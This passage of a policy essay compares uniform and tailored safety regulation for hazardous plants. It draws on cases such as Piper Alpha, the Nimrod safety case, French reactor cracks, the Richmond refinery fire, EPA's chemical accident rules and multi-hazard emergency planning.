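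Its most serious omission is that too little safety can cause far greater losses than too much. Suppose a shortfall causes ten times the loss of an equal excess, and the best levels are spread evenly on either side of the average. The loss under the uniform rule is then 49.5. If half the tailoring regulator's errors are 2 above its bias and half are 2 below, the loss under tailoring is 12.5 with a bias of 1 towards strictness, but 48.5 with the same bias towards laxness, almost as much as under the uniform rule.

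For catastrophic hazards, then, whether a rule is too strict or too lax matters as much as the size of the error. A regulator who writes a uniform rule can reduce the expected loss by making it stricter than the average site needs and accepting some waste at safer sites. *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation* (Decker, 2018) reports a related view that prescriptive rules will always be needed as a backstop where conduct could cause widespread, catastrophic harm, as in a nuclear accident.

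Economists have not found a general answer to whether regulators should have to treat firms equally. *The Ambiguous Case for Letting Regulators Tailor Standards* describes settings in which such a duty is definitely desirable, others in which it is undesirable, and others in which the case is ambiguous. It bases these conclusions on efficiency, not on the usual political arguments for equal treatment.

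### Equal protection for people near different plants

People who live near different plants have the same claim to government protection. If officials negotiate each plant's requirements separately, a town with good lawyers may get better protection than a town without them. A uniform rule entitles both towns to the same protection, and residents can insist on it without first proving that their plant is unusually dangerous.

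The difficulty is deciding what should be equal. Krier compared uniformity to a group of people agreeing to wear the same outfit, who would look foolish if they all wore the same size.

American air pollution law can be described as uniform or tailored, depending on whether the description refers to the air people breathe or the controls on each factory. Krier called its air quality standards uniform because they limit the concentration of a pollutant such as ozone to the same level in every state. Morag-Levine describes the approach as tailored because factories in areas with dirty air need stricter controls than factories elsewhere if both areas are to meet the same limit.

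Accident risk raises the same problem. Suppose a city plant has 100,000 neighbours, a desert plant has 10, and each neighbour has a one-in-a-million chance per year of being killed by the nearby plant. Each person is equally protected, but the expected number of deaths is 0.1 per year in the city and 0.00001 in the desert. A regulator who wanted to save the most lives for a given sum would spend more in the city. The ten people in the desert could fairly object if their risk rose as a result.

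The equality argument supports a uniform limit on the risk to any one person more than it supports identical equipment. To give its workers the same chance of surviving a leak, a plant in the desert may need a paramedic on site when a plant in the city does not.

Krier also doubted that uniform pollution standards helped poor people. Under varied standards they would probably live in the more polluted areas, but they may also bear a disproportionate share of cleanup costs, and they have little political influence over either kind of policy. This objection is weaker for a single hazardous plant. If the operator obtains a lenient safety plan, it keeps much of the saving while its neighbours bear the extra risk. A minimum standard that officials can't negotiate away protects those neighbours, even if it doesn't settle how much more a plant in a crowded area should do.

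### Bargaining and capture

A regulator is "captured" when it comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Tailored requirements create more opportunities for this, because officials can make valuable concessions to one operator at a time. The operator has experts, and it has a strong interest in every meeting. Its neighbours may not know about the meeting, and outsiders may be unable to tell a sensible adjustment from a favour.

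Tailoring also lets an operator influence its own requirement. If officials require less of plants where a precaution would be expensive, an operator has a reason to make the precaution look expensive. Once officials have fixed a uniform rule, the operator gains nothing by doing this unless they also grant exemptions.

Flexible building rules proved costly in New Zealand after the country reformed its building law in 1991. Builders could use new methods if the building met general performance objectives, and they could get a certificate from either the local authority or a private certifier, whose certificates the authority had to accept. From the mid-1990s, water leaked into buildings with certain kinds of synthetic cladding, affecting as many as 18,000 homes, according to some reports. May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, found that neither the authorities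 nor the private certifiers could properly judge the new methods. Some authorities also avoided strict regulation because they wanted to attract development. Developers could choose where to build and who would certify the work, and approval standards fell.

The New Zealand case is good evidence that operators will look for a lenient regulator if the law lets them choose one. It is weaker evidence against flexible requirements in general, because the law set no performance objective for providing shelter, gave little detail on keeping out moisture and did not require inspections during construction. Two official inquiries found systemic failures but still supported the performance-based approach. A nuclear operator, unlike a New Zealand developer, cannot pick another regulator in the same country.

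Fixed rules also make it easier to hold the regulator to account. If a valve specified by the regulator proves inadequate, people know that the regulator chose it. Decker notes that fixed rules limit officials' discretion, and that critics of goal-based financial regulation suspect that governments favor it because it shifts the blame for failures onto firms.

However, an industry can influence a general rule too, and any concession it wins then applies to every plant. Lawmakers can also write a special arrangement in general terms. Krier cites a federal law that let any state set its own emission standards for new cars if it had adopted such standards before 30 March 1966. When Congress drafted this wording in 1967, it knew that only California qualified.

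Exemptions can bring back individual bargaining after a uniform rule takes effect, as they did for scores of American petrochemical plants under the 2024 air pollution rule. Even then, outsiders can compare each exemption with the published requirement, which they could not do if there were no common requirement.

### Comparison and enforcement

Inspectors who apply the same requirement at many plants learn what compliance looks like and can spot the plant that falls short. They also have less to disagree about. May lists inconsistent decisions as a likely drawback of performance-based rules, because inspectors might disagree about what is acceptable. Among four American agencies that Diver studied, the mine safety regulator had the most cases and the clearest standard for setting penalties.

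Clear rules matter most when staff work far from their supervisors, or when operators can easily hide a violation. Diver gives the unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals as an example of a violation that is easy to hide. A supervisor can check whether an inspector recorded a missing valve on a lorry, but not the inspector's general impression of it.

The objection is that the easiest things to check may not be the most important. According to Decker, a presidential inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident concluded that the regulatory system had created "rule-following automatons". Staff training had put too little emphasis on the principles of reactor safety. Operators who know the procedures but not the reasons for them may not know what to do when an accident unfolds in an unfamiliar way.

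An experiment in India tested whether inspectors should treat all plants alike when deciding which to visit. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with an environmental regulator, identified in their data record as the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, to double the inspection rate at a group of industrial plants. Officials normally chose which plants to visit, but the researchers required the board to assign the extra inspections at random.

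The additional visits led to more enforcement. In a 2014 version of the study, Duflo and colleagues reported that the board was more than twice as likely to inspect treatment plants as comparison plants, and more than twice as likely to cite them for violations. But it was no more likely to find extreme polluters, whose emissions were about five times the permitted level, and compliance rose only slightly.

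The researchers attributed the weak effect to poor targeting. When officials chose which plants to visit, they inspected half of them less than once a year and might visit the ones they expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues built a model of enforcement from the experiment and used it to simulate other ways of assigning visits. Inspections that officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the officials had poor information about the plants. In the model, better monitoring reduced emissions further.

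The finding concerns officials' discretion over which plants to inspect. The trial did not test whether each plant should have its own emission limit, so the finding counts against inspecting every plant equally often but is compatible with holding every plant to the same standard. The threefold difference comes from the simulation, while the small rise in compliance is a direct experimental result.

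How well the result applies to catastrophic hazards depends on what inspectors can observe. A pollution inspector can measure emissions, find a bad plant and return to it, but an inspector at a chemical works has to judge the risk of an explosion from indirect evidence. If that evidence is a poor guide, officials will confidently target the wrong plants.

The distribution of harm also differs. In Gujarat, the largest gains came from a few very dirty plants, and overlooking a moderate polluter did limited damage. With catastrophic hazards, one plant that had always looked satisfactory could cause most of the harm an industry does in a generation. Regulators of these hazards therefore have a reason to visit every plant at some minimum rate, choose a few extra visits at random and direct the rest at the plants that worry them. European inspection rules for chemical sites already allow some of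 this.

### Shared learning and the French reactors

Uniform requirements can make plants more alike, which makes their pooled accident records more useful because a fault at one plant is better evidence about the others. They can also make the records easier to compare.

The blog post *Against Legal Harmonization* objects that when everyone adopts the same law, nobody can see how the alternatives would have worked. It argues that as an international treaty has brought national copyright laws closer together, countries have stopped producing evidence about how long copyright should last. The same could happen with safety rules if every plant had to test its pumps monthly and no one could find out whether weekly tests were better.

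Catastrophes are too rare to show which of two rules is safer, so the objection that uniform requirements prevent experiments has limited force for them. Experiments are more useful for frequent events, such as pump failures, false alarms and mistakes in drills. A regulator could let operators try different testing schedules for a pump while still requiring every operator to have a working pump.

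France has standardised its reactors more than most countries have. At the end of 2021 it had 56 in operation, all cooled by pressurised water and all run by one company, EDF. They came in three main power classes, with 32 reactors of about 900 megawatts of electrical output, 20 of about 1,300 and four of about 1,450. When EDF found a leak through a cracked reactor vessel lid at Bugey in 1991, it could check its other reactors for the same type of crack and replace lids where necessary.

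The same similarity became a problem thirty years later. In late 2021 EDF found cracks at the Civaux 1 reactor, in pipes that would carry emergency cooling water to the core. They were caused by stress corrosion, in which a metal under strain cracks in a corrosive environment. EDF soon had all four of its largest reactors out of service because they shared a design, and it found similar cracks at Penly, a plant in the 1,300-megawatt class. By late August 2022, 32 of the 56 reactors were shut down, some because of corrosion and others for maintenance, part of which the pandemic had delayed. French nuclear output fell by more than a fifth that year, during a European energy crisis.

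The cracks did not cause an accident, and standardisation helped EDF deal with them. After the first discovery, engineers knew where to look in other reactors, and they could use similar repairs at several plants. But standardisation also forced the company to choose between running reactors that might share a fault in a safety system and closing many of them at once. Differences within the fleet limited the damage, as the 900-megawatt reactors had a different pipe layout and proved much less vulnerable.

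Building all reactors to one design makes shutdowns from design faults rarer but larger. Suppose there are 60 reactors, and each design has a 2 per cent chance per year of revealing a fault that shuts every reactor built to it. If all 60 share one design, there is a 2 per cent chance each year of losing them all. If there are ten designs with six reactors each, and the faults are independent, the yearly chance of losing at least one group of six is about 18 per cent, but losing all 60 is almost impossible. The expected number of reactors lost is 1.2 per year in both cases.

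Standardisation lowers the expected number of reactors shut by design faults if shared experience makes those faults rarer. Suppose a country has 60 reactors, and each design has a 2 per cent chance per year of a fault that shuts every reactor using it. The expected loss is 1.2 reactors per year, whether the country uses one design or ten designs with six reactors each. If shared experience halves the chance for the single design to 1 per cent, the expected loss falls to 0.6 reactors per year, but a fault would still shut all 60. A country that could replace six reactors with other power stations, but not 60, might reasonably prefer the ten designs.

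The French experience concerns identical equipment, but uniform requirements don't always lead to identical equipment. A regulator can require all operators to report cracks promptly and in the same terms even if their plants have different pipes. Engineers at one plant would then learn that a certain steel had cracked under certain conditions at another, and could check whether their own pipes were at risk. They would not have a ready-made repair, but a single design error would be less likely to affect every plant.

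## Arguments for tailored requirements and the safety case

Defenders of tailored requirements argue that facilities differ in ways no rule-writer can foresee and that operators know their own plants best. For example, engineers who hear that a certain steel has cracked at another plant still have to find out where their own plant uses it and how hot it gets there. Defenders also argue that people understand a plan better if they wrote it, and that fixed rules go out of date and encourage operators to do only what an inspector will check. They conclude that the law should make each operator work out what safety requires at its own plant and prove that it has done so.

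### What operators know and rule-writers do not

In September 1998 an explosion at Esso's Longford gas plant in the Australian state of Victoria killed two workers and left much of the state without gas for ten days. Victoria then required safety cases from about 50 hazardous sites. *Safety Case Implementation* (Cooke and Sheers, 2003), written by two officials of the state's safety regulator, WorkSafe, describes the results. The sites included four oil refineries, seven warehouses, chemical factories and fuel terminals.

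A graded rule could deal with the difference between a refinery and a warehouse, so tailoring has an advantage only if sites in the same class differ in important ways. They did in Victoria, where many sites were more than 30 years old and some had changed owners several times. Two refineries built to similar plans may have little in common after three decades of repairs and alterations.

Many Victorian operators began with generic methods for finding hazards and gradually made them more specific. Some workshops started as checks against engineering codes and turned into studies of what people at the site actually did. Cooke and Sheers report that operators then adopted new procedures that a check against codes would not normally have produced. This is good evidence that local study finds things a general rule misses. However, it comes from the officials who ran the programme, and they could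 not say how many accidents the new procedures prevented.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that planning duties leave decisions to those who know the most about the risks and how to control them, so the precautions may be cheaper and work better. But that knowledge is spread across a company. In the Victorian workshops, workers and managers disagreed widely about which hazards mattered, and people who worked under the same procedures interpreted those procedures differently. Someone has to bring these people together before the operator has the best knowledge of its plant.

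Knowing about a risk doesn't give a company enough reason to reduce it, since the neighbours bear part of the harm. Operators' knowledge is therefore a reason to let them choose their precautions, but a much weaker reason to let them choose whether to look for hazards at all.

People tend to accept rules they made themselves. Coglianese and Lazer expect managers and employees to find their own organisation's rules more reasonable than the government's, and so to follow them more often. Similarly, WorkSafe found that workers at plants owned by international companies thought little of rigid safety systems sent from abroad. A distant head office can know as little about a site as a regulator does. At some sites where workers helped to identify hazards from the beginning, unions reported a fundamental change in safety.

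Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan made the best-known argument about box-ticking in *Going by the Book* (1982). They argued that inspectors who apply rules literally penalise harmless departures from them and miss dangers that no rule covers. Operators come to resent the inspectors, do the minimum and stop volunteering information.

American meat inspection shows how a rule can become outdated. Inspectors traditionally examined carcasses by sight and smell, which don't reliably detect bacteria, a growing concern as processing methods changed. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began to require each plant to identify the points in its own process where it could control contamination, set a limit for each point and monitor it. However, regulators can also replace an outdated rule with a better uniform one, such as a bacterial test for every plant.

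Coglianese and Lazer describe when each kind of regulation is suitable. If plants are much alike, the regulator can specify the equipment. If plants differ but their results are easy to measure, it can set a limit and let operators decide how to meet it. Requiring operators to plan works better when plants differ and results are hard to measure, as is usually the case with catastrophes.

### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

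Britain began requiring safety cases for its offshore oil industry after the deadliest offshore oil accident in history. On the evening of 6 July 1988, a pump failed on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform run by Occidental Petroleum, and the night shift started the spare. They did not know that a maintenance crew had removed a safety valve from the spare's pipework that day and covered the opening with a plate that was not leak-tight. One permit recorded the missing valve and another recorded work on the pump, but nobody had cross-referenced them. Light oil escaped through the plate and exploded.

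The platform had fire-resistant walls, but the explosion broke them. The crew had switched the fire pumps to manual starting so that they would not suck in divers working nearby, and after the explosion nobody could reach the controls. Two neighbouring platforms kept sending oil into the pipeline they shared with Piper Alpha. About 20 minutes later, a gas pipeline from one of them burst. Many of the men had gathered in the accommodation block to wait for a helicopter rescue, and smoke killed most of those who stayed there. In all, 167 people died, including two rescuers, and 61 survived.

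An inspector with a list of required equipment could have confirmed that Piper Alpha had walls, pumps and a permit system. The danger came from how these combined with the divers, the shift change and the neighbouring platforms' pipelines. That supports tailoring, but some of the failures were ordinary ones that a general rule could address. For example, in 1989, before the official inquiry had reported, the government required every platform to have emergency valves that could shut off its pipelines.

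Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster and published his report in November 1990. He found that government inspectors had visited the platform the month before the disaster, but too superficially for the visit to be much use as a test of its safety. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations. It moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). It also began to replace detailed rules with goals, and required each operator to submit a safety case for the regulator to accept.

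Regulations passed in 1992 made the safety case a legal requirement. Each case had to cover the operator's management as well as its equipment, and show that people could survive in a temporary refuge until they could leave. From November 1995, no existing platform could operate without an accepted case. Large chemical sites on land had prepared similar reports since the 1980s, so Cullen was extending a method that British regulators already knew.

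### A small safety case, step by step

A safety case consists of claims, the arguments for them and the evidence for those arguments. Suppose an operator writes one for a gas compressor on a platform with 40 people aboard. The main claim, supported by three smaller ones, is that the risk from a compressor fire is as low as reasonably practicable.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Serious leaks are rare | The crew replaces seals before they wear out | Leak records from this compressor and similar ones; inspection reports |
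| A leak will seldom feed a long fire | Detectors close a valve that cuts off the gas | Monthly valve tests; detector test records |
| People can survive until they leave | The refuge keeps out smoke for an hour, and everyone can leave in 40 minutes | A fire test of the walls; timed drills at night |

A regulator can challenge any part of this safety case. For example, the drills may have included no injured people, or the leak records may come from platforms with newer seals. If the evidence for one claim fails, the reader can see which part of the argument depended on it.

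Next, the operator must show that it has taken enough precautions. In British law a precaution is "reasonably practicable" unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The test dates from a 1949 case about a miner killed when an unsupported roadway collapsed.

Suppose the compressor has a serious leak once in ten years, one leak in 50 catches fire, and the valve fails to close one time in 20. The chance of a long fire is then:

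1/10 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 1/10,000 per year

If such a fire would kill 20 people, the expected number of deaths is 0.002 per year. If valves fail independently, adding a second valve would make the chance that both fail 1 in 400 and reduce the expected deaths to 0.0001 per year. Over 20 years, it would prevent 0.038 deaths on average, which is worth £76,000 at £2 million per death prevented.

If the second valve costs £300,000, its cost is about four times its benefit. The law does not specify whether four times is "grossly" disproportionate. An operator could argue that it is, while a regulator who drew the line at ten times would expect the operator to buy the valve. HSE starts from established good practice, so an operator needs a strong reason to leave out a standard precaution. This makes the tailored requirement partly uniform.

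The calculation also depends on the valves failing independently. If one hydraulic system closes both, and it fails one time in 100, the chance that neither valve closes is about 1 in 80. That is five times the figure in the safety case, even if every test record is accurate.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case, which the manufacturer BAE Systems had compiled for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, had missed this danger.

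The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated, and in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) he called the safety case a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified". QinetiQ, the ministry's independent adviser, failed to challenge the work properly. Those involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, so they used the safety case to document that conclusion.

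A safety case can therefore become a box-ticking exercise even when the rules prescribe no checklist. Defenders of safety cases can reply that Haddon-Cave wanted to keep them in an improved form. He proposed calling them "risk cases", making them much shorter, and having them written in-house as far as possible. The last proposal fits the argument about authorship, since the people who fly and service the aircraft learn very little from a document compiled by an outside company. But an operator without enough skilled staff will still be tempted to buy its safety case from a contractor.

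Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised a deeper objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Because of confirmation bias, people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She proposed that engineers instead try to show how the system could become unsafe. In the compressor example, someone writing a safety case would collect test results showing that the valves close, while an engineer following her advice would ask what could make both fail at once.

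A regulator can build some of this scepticism into the process. WorkSafe inspected sections of unfinished safety cases at the sites, and Cooke and Sheers say that these trial assessments exposed blind spots and basic assumptions that had not been questioned. Officials who had dealt with an operator while it was preparing its case could not make the final assessment. QinetiQ's part in the Nimrod case showed that independence alone is not enough. The reviewer also needs the time and the motive to find faults. A fixed checklist has one advantage here, because the operator has to answer at least some questions it did not choose.

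### The need for skilled regulators

Checking a safety case requires people with the expertise to write one. WorkSafe assigned one officer to every eight sites and had to compete for experts with industry and other Australian regulators. Cooke and Sheers thought a shortage of experts would have been crippling if all the states had started at the same time.

Operators complained mainly that they did not know what standard they had to meet. WorkSafe thought nobody could define it before licensing began. It also declined to comment on drafts, partly because it did not want to approve in advance what it would later have to judge. It finished its assessment method only about six months before the deadline, too late to help operators prepare. Half the sites that submitted safety cases had their assessments extended from six months to twelve. Most of these sites were warehouses or gas distributors,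 or had other problems common to their industry.

About a tenth of the original sites left the scheme by reducing their stocks of dangerous substances. One operator, a chemical salvage company, decided recovering arsenic was not worth the expense of a safety case. A smaller stock makes a site safer, but arsenic that a company stops recovering may end up somewhere with fewer controls.

The number of officials a safety case system needs depends on how many sites it covers. According to EPA, 11,510 facilities were registered under its Risk Management Program in 2023. At one officer for every eight sites, they would need about 1,440 officers, though many of the facilities are simple and would need less attention. The United States has only about 130 oil refineries, which would need 16 or 17 officers at the same rate, so a system limited to refineries would be much easier to staff.

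The legal scholar Rena Steinzor opposed bringing the safety case system to the United States in *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011), written after the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster. She doubted that underfunded American agencies could judge safety cases properly. She also thought the system conflicted with American legal practice, in which outsiders expect to read what a regulator requires and challenge it in court. A safety case is largely between the operator and the regulator, and much of it may be confidential.

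Congress could answer the objection about staff by funding more positions, though it would have to sustain that funding. The objection about secrecy is harder to answer. An operator could publish a summary, but outsiders would need the details to find a fault like the shared hydraulic system. The Transportation Research Board study concludes more generally that regulators should choose a type of rule to suit their own capacity as well as the hazard.

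### Accident records before and after safety cases

HSE started its database of offshore oil and gas releases in October 1992, on Cullen's recommendation, only months before the safety case regulations took effect, so British data don't allow a clean comparison of leaks before and after the regulations. Serious releases became less common over the next decade and a half, but the number rose from 61 in 2008–09 to 85 the following year. The long decline is consistent with the view that safety cases worked, but better equipment, the new regulator and an industry safety campaign that began in 1997 could also explain it.

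Disasters are an even poorer guide to whether the safety case regulations work. Piper Alpha, in 1988, was Britain's only platform disaster on that scale in the 21 years after the first North Sea gas in 1967. There were none in the 30 years after the regulations took effect in 1993. That record is encouraging, but if the underlying rate had stayed at one in 21 years, the chance of 30 years without such a disaster would still have been about 24 per cent.

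Comparing countries provides more data, but the countries also differ in more ways. *Regulatory approaches*, a 2017 article, collected figures on major incidents, spills and deaths in the oil and gas industries of the United States, Britain, Norway and Australia. It concluded that the data did not show either the American approach or the safety case to be superior. It also reviewed accidents in which the company had identified the hazard but failed to control it in daily operation. A better document would not have prevented those accidents without a change in how people worked.

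The best statistical evidence for planning duties comes from the regulation of ordinary pollution. In the 1990s, 14 American states began to require plants that used toxic chemicals to review their processes and set their own goals and procedures for reducing risk. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, some in these states and some elsewhere. Plants under a planning duty reduced their toxic releases more than the others did and were more likely to cut pollution at its source.

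Bennear compared changes over time, so plants that had always been clean did not make the rules look effective. The states that adopted the rules may still have differed from the others in other ways, such as public pressure on polluters. The plants also reported their own releases, so part of any decline could come from changes in what they counted.

The larger difficulty is applying the result to disasters. A plant that reduces its routine solvent emissions saves money on solvent every year, and its managers can see whether the plan is working. But if they reduce the annual chance of an explosion from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, they will probably see no difference in their lifetimes. Bennear's study shows that firms told to plan may do more than fill in forms, but not whether they plan equally well for events they have never experienced.

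### The Richmond refinery fire

The most prominent attempt to bring safety cases to American industry followed a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. On 6 August 2012 a corroded pipe burst and released a cloud of hot hydrocarbon vapour. The cloud surrounded 19 employees, who all escaped before or just as it caught fire. About 15,000 people in the area sought medical treatment, many for the effects of smoke.

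Since 1992, American refineries had followed OSHA's process safety standard, whose core is a hazard analysis that each firm carries out itself. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't make rules, proposed the safety case as an alternative. The OSHA standard already let operators tailor their precautions. The board's proposal would also have required them to reduce risk as far as practicable and, before they could operate, to persuade a regulator that they had done so.

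In support, the board repeated an insurer's statement that American refineries lost three times as much from accidents as a group of refineries in the European Union. Critics disputed both the figure and what the board inferred from it. Insurers count damaged equipment and lost production, so a month-long shutdown at a large refinery when fuel prices are high can produce a bigger loss than a fire that kills several people at a small one. If the American refineries were twice the size of the European ones, three times the loss per refinery would be one and a half times the loss per barrel of capacity.

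Even a reliable ratio would not show that safety cases caused the difference. Refineries also differ in age, maintenance and the crude oil they process, and European countries don't all regulate them in the same way. To isolate the effect, a researcher would want to compare how losses changed after a country adopted safety cases with how they changed at similar refineries elsewhere that kept their old rules.

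In January 2014, two of the board's three members voted to delay the proposal for further study. California chose a middle course with a refinery rule that took effect in October 2017. Operators must study how their equipment could corrode or crack, rank possible precautions with the inherently safer ones first, and put the best feasible ones in place. Workers have a right to take part. California thus adopted much of the analysis in a safety case, and a stronger duty to act on it, but a refinery can run without the regulator first accepting a safety case, the decision that took so much of WorkSafe's time.

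### The duty to look for safer alternatives

The 2024 amendments to the Risk Management Program apply a similar idea to refineries and chemical plants across the country. Operators of Program 3 processes, which have the most demanding federal prevention duties, must consider using less of a dangerous substance, replacing it, handling it under milder conditions or simplifying the process. They must also consider other precautions, such as blast walls, alarms and checklists.

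Some of these operators have to go further. They must assess whether the inherently safer options are practicable, and after each assessment they must put in place at least one such option, a passive safeguard such as a blast wall, or an equally protective combination of other measures. This stricter duty applies to:

- plants within a mile of another refinery or chemical plant with a covered process
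- refineries that use hydrofluoric acid, a highly toxic chemical, in making petrol
- plants that have had a reportable accident since their last hazard analysis.

EPA's February 2026 proposal would remove all these duties for existing processes and keep only the initial study for new ones. The agency argues that owners and operators are best placed to decide when a safer technology makes sense, and that a substitute can introduce new hazards. EPA could still use enforcement to require safer technology at plants that have accidents.

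This argument treats operators' local knowledge as a reason not to require them to apply it. An operator knows best whether it could replace hydrofluoric acid at its refinery. But EPA estimates that modifying or replacing a hydrofluoric acid unit would cost between $50 million and $900 million, which gives the operator a strong reason not to study the question. EPA answers that a compulsory assessment could itself lead operators to leave out the expensive options. That is possible, but operators can leave them out more easily if they have no duty to do an assessment.

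EPA's accident figures support both sides. Reportable accidents under the programme fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, before operators had to comply with the 2024 rule, which suggests that many plants were improving without it. At a public hearing in March, the American Chemistry Council, an industry group, similarly said that its members had reported 22 per cent fewer unplanned releases in 2024 than in 2017, according to The New Lede's *Proposed EPA rollbacks would put communities at greater risk for chemical disasters*.

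EPA also points out that plants under the stricter duty had only 91 of the 335 accidents with effects outside the site between 2014 and 2023. But that is 27 per cent of the accidents, at 662 plants that made up less than 6 per cent of all registered facilities. Their accident rate per facility was about six times that of the rest. Part of this gap exists because having an accident is one of the ways a plant comes under the duty. Even so, the figures are little evidence that the 2024 rule picked out the wrong plants.

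EPA's better argument is about cost. The agency estimates that studying and installing safer measures at the 662 plants would cost about $209 million a year, while accidents at those plants cost about $278 million a year. The measures would have to prevent three-quarters of that damage to pay for themselves, and EPA knows of no evidence that they would. But the comparison leaves out harm that the agency could not price, and ten years of records may not include the kind of catastrophe the rule is mainly meant to prevent.

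EPA found that six of 43 refineries with hydrofluoric acid units accounted for 89 per cent of the group's accident costs, and it infers that most of the others manage the risk well. The same caution applies to this inference, because severe accidents are so rare that a few refineries would probably account for most of the losses in any decade even if all 43 were equally dangerous.

New Jersey has long had a similar requirement. In 2019 EPA cited accident rates there as evidence that such rules did not work, but in 2022 it decided that the state had too few accidents in the relevant industries, between zero and two a year, to support any conclusion. The later reading was sounder, so New Jersey's record is not evidence for or against the rule.

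The federal duty has been unstable since EPA first adopted a version in 2017. Most of that year's new requirements never took effect, according to EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026). The agency withdrew that version in 2019 and restored the duty in 2024. An operator that has ignored the duty since 2017 has so far saved money and broken no federal deadline, which gives others a reason to wait.

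Operators must comply with the duties in EPA's 2024 rule by 10 May 2027 unless a new rule changes the date. Some states and industry groups have challenged the 2024 rule in court. California's own rule requires its refineries to analyse safer options whatever EPA decides.

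## What emergency plans can share, and what happens when they are copied

Each plant can fail in its own way, so operators need local knowledge to prevent accidents. Emergency plans vary less from plant to plant, because a county evacuating a neighbourhood needs warnings, buses and shelters whether the danger is gas, radiation or a flood. Planners can therefore reuse much of one plan in another, but they can also copy a plan without checking whether it would work in its new setting.

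### One plan for many hazards

The sociologists E. L. Quarantelli and Russell Dynes, who helped found the Disaster Research Center, argued that a community should have one general emergency plan. They distinguished the problems a hazard causes directly, such as burns or flooded roads, from those that arise because many people respond at once. Coordination is difficult in almost every disaster. Quarantelli's *Twenty Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing* (1994) reports that researchers counted 346 organisations at the scene of a large fire near Nanticoke, Canada, in 1990. Officials there would have had to work with many people they didn't know, regardless of the type of fire.

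Quarantelli reports other patterns that recur across hazards. The same kinds of warning persuade people to leave, whether the threat is a cyclone or a chemical spill. Ordinary survivors do most of the early search and rescue. The less seriously injured tend to get treatment first, and some hospitals fill up while others have room. He concluded that one organisation should coordinate planning for every hazard, because separate plans cost more and leave gaps and overlaps.

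He thought disasters differed, and that planners should sort them by features such as warning time, speed, duration and extent, which the name of the hazard may not reveal. Most explosions and earthquakes, for example, come without warning, while one chemical may burn and another may poison people.

The argument for separate plans is that some hazards need their own detection, protection and expertise. People can't see or smell radiation, so responders need instruments and the training to read them. Firefighters normally hurry to a fire, but hurrying into a cloud of an unidentified chemical can turn a small accident into a large one. Quarantelli himself gave this last example and accepted special provisions within a general plan for tasks such as decontaminating an area after a release of radiation. The two sides therefore differ mainly over how much the special provisions should cover and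 who should be in charge of them.

American guidance now combines the two approaches. Under the usual format in FEMA's *Comprehensive Preparedness Guide 101*, a county writes a basic plan that sets out who is in charge, annexes for functions such as warning and mass care, and annexes for particular hazards. The county writes its evacuation procedure once, and the annex for a chemical plant adds only what is different about a gas release.

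A county can have all these documents and still be unprepared. Perry and Lindell (2003), in *Preparedness for Emergency Response*, distinguish the written plan from the continuing process of planning, which includes training, exercises and settling disagreements between organisations. They worried that the rush to write terrorism plans after September 2001 was drawing attention away from that process. A county that copies another's plan gets the text but not the agreements behind it. If the original plan has the hospital taking 50 casualties, the county copying it can't rely on that figure until it has asked its own hospital.

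### A chlorine plant and a reactor in one county

Suppose a county has one school a mile from a chlorine plant and another 5 miles from a reactor. The county has one siren network and 30 buses, and the buses can reach either school 45 minutes after the county calls them.

A chlorine cloud moving at 3 metres per second would reach the first school, a mile away, in about nine minutes. The buses would arrive long after the gas, so the staff would have to keep the pupils indoors, close the windows and turn off the ventilation.

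The buses might reach the second school before the plume. In the fastest release that the NRC's 1978 task force considered, the plume could reach the school an hour after the first failure. If the operator took the full 30 minutes allowed to declare the emergency and notify the county, the buses would arrive 75 minutes after the failure, 15 minutes after the plume. If the release began several hours after the failure, the buses would have plenty of time.

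The safest part of the building even differs between the two hazards. Chlorine is heavier than air and collects in low places, so the pupils should go upstairs, whereas a basement gives better protection from a radioactive cloud. A planner who copied the sheltering instructions from the reactor's plan into the chlorine plant's plan would send children to the basement, the most dangerous floor during a chlorine leak.

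| Function | What the county can share | Chlorine plant | Reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | An officer on duty day and night | Gas detectors, and the smell | Radiation instruments and people trained to use them |
| Warning | Sirens and telephone alerts | Needed within minutes | Often possible before a release |
| Shelter | Advice to go in and close the windows | Upper floor | Basement or inner room |
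| Evacuation | Buses, drivers and traffic police | Mainly for people the gas has not reached | Often possible before the plume arrives |
| Medical care | Ambulances and hospital beds | Oxygen and help with breathing | Contamination checks and, for some releases, potassium iodide |
| Aftermath | Reception centres and public information | Usually hours or days | Possibly months of checks on food, milk and land |

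Some entries for each hazard are the same everywhere. Chlorine gas sinks in every county, so a national agency can write the advice about this once for all chlorine plants. Other facts have to come from the county, such as who can turn off the school's ventilation and whether the bridge on the evacuation route can carry a loaded bus.

Sharing also creates a problem that can't be seen from either annex alone, because both list the same 30 buses. If an earthquake damaged the chlorine plant and the reactor on the same day, the county would have promised each bus to both sites.

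### The Gulf of Mexico oil-spill plans

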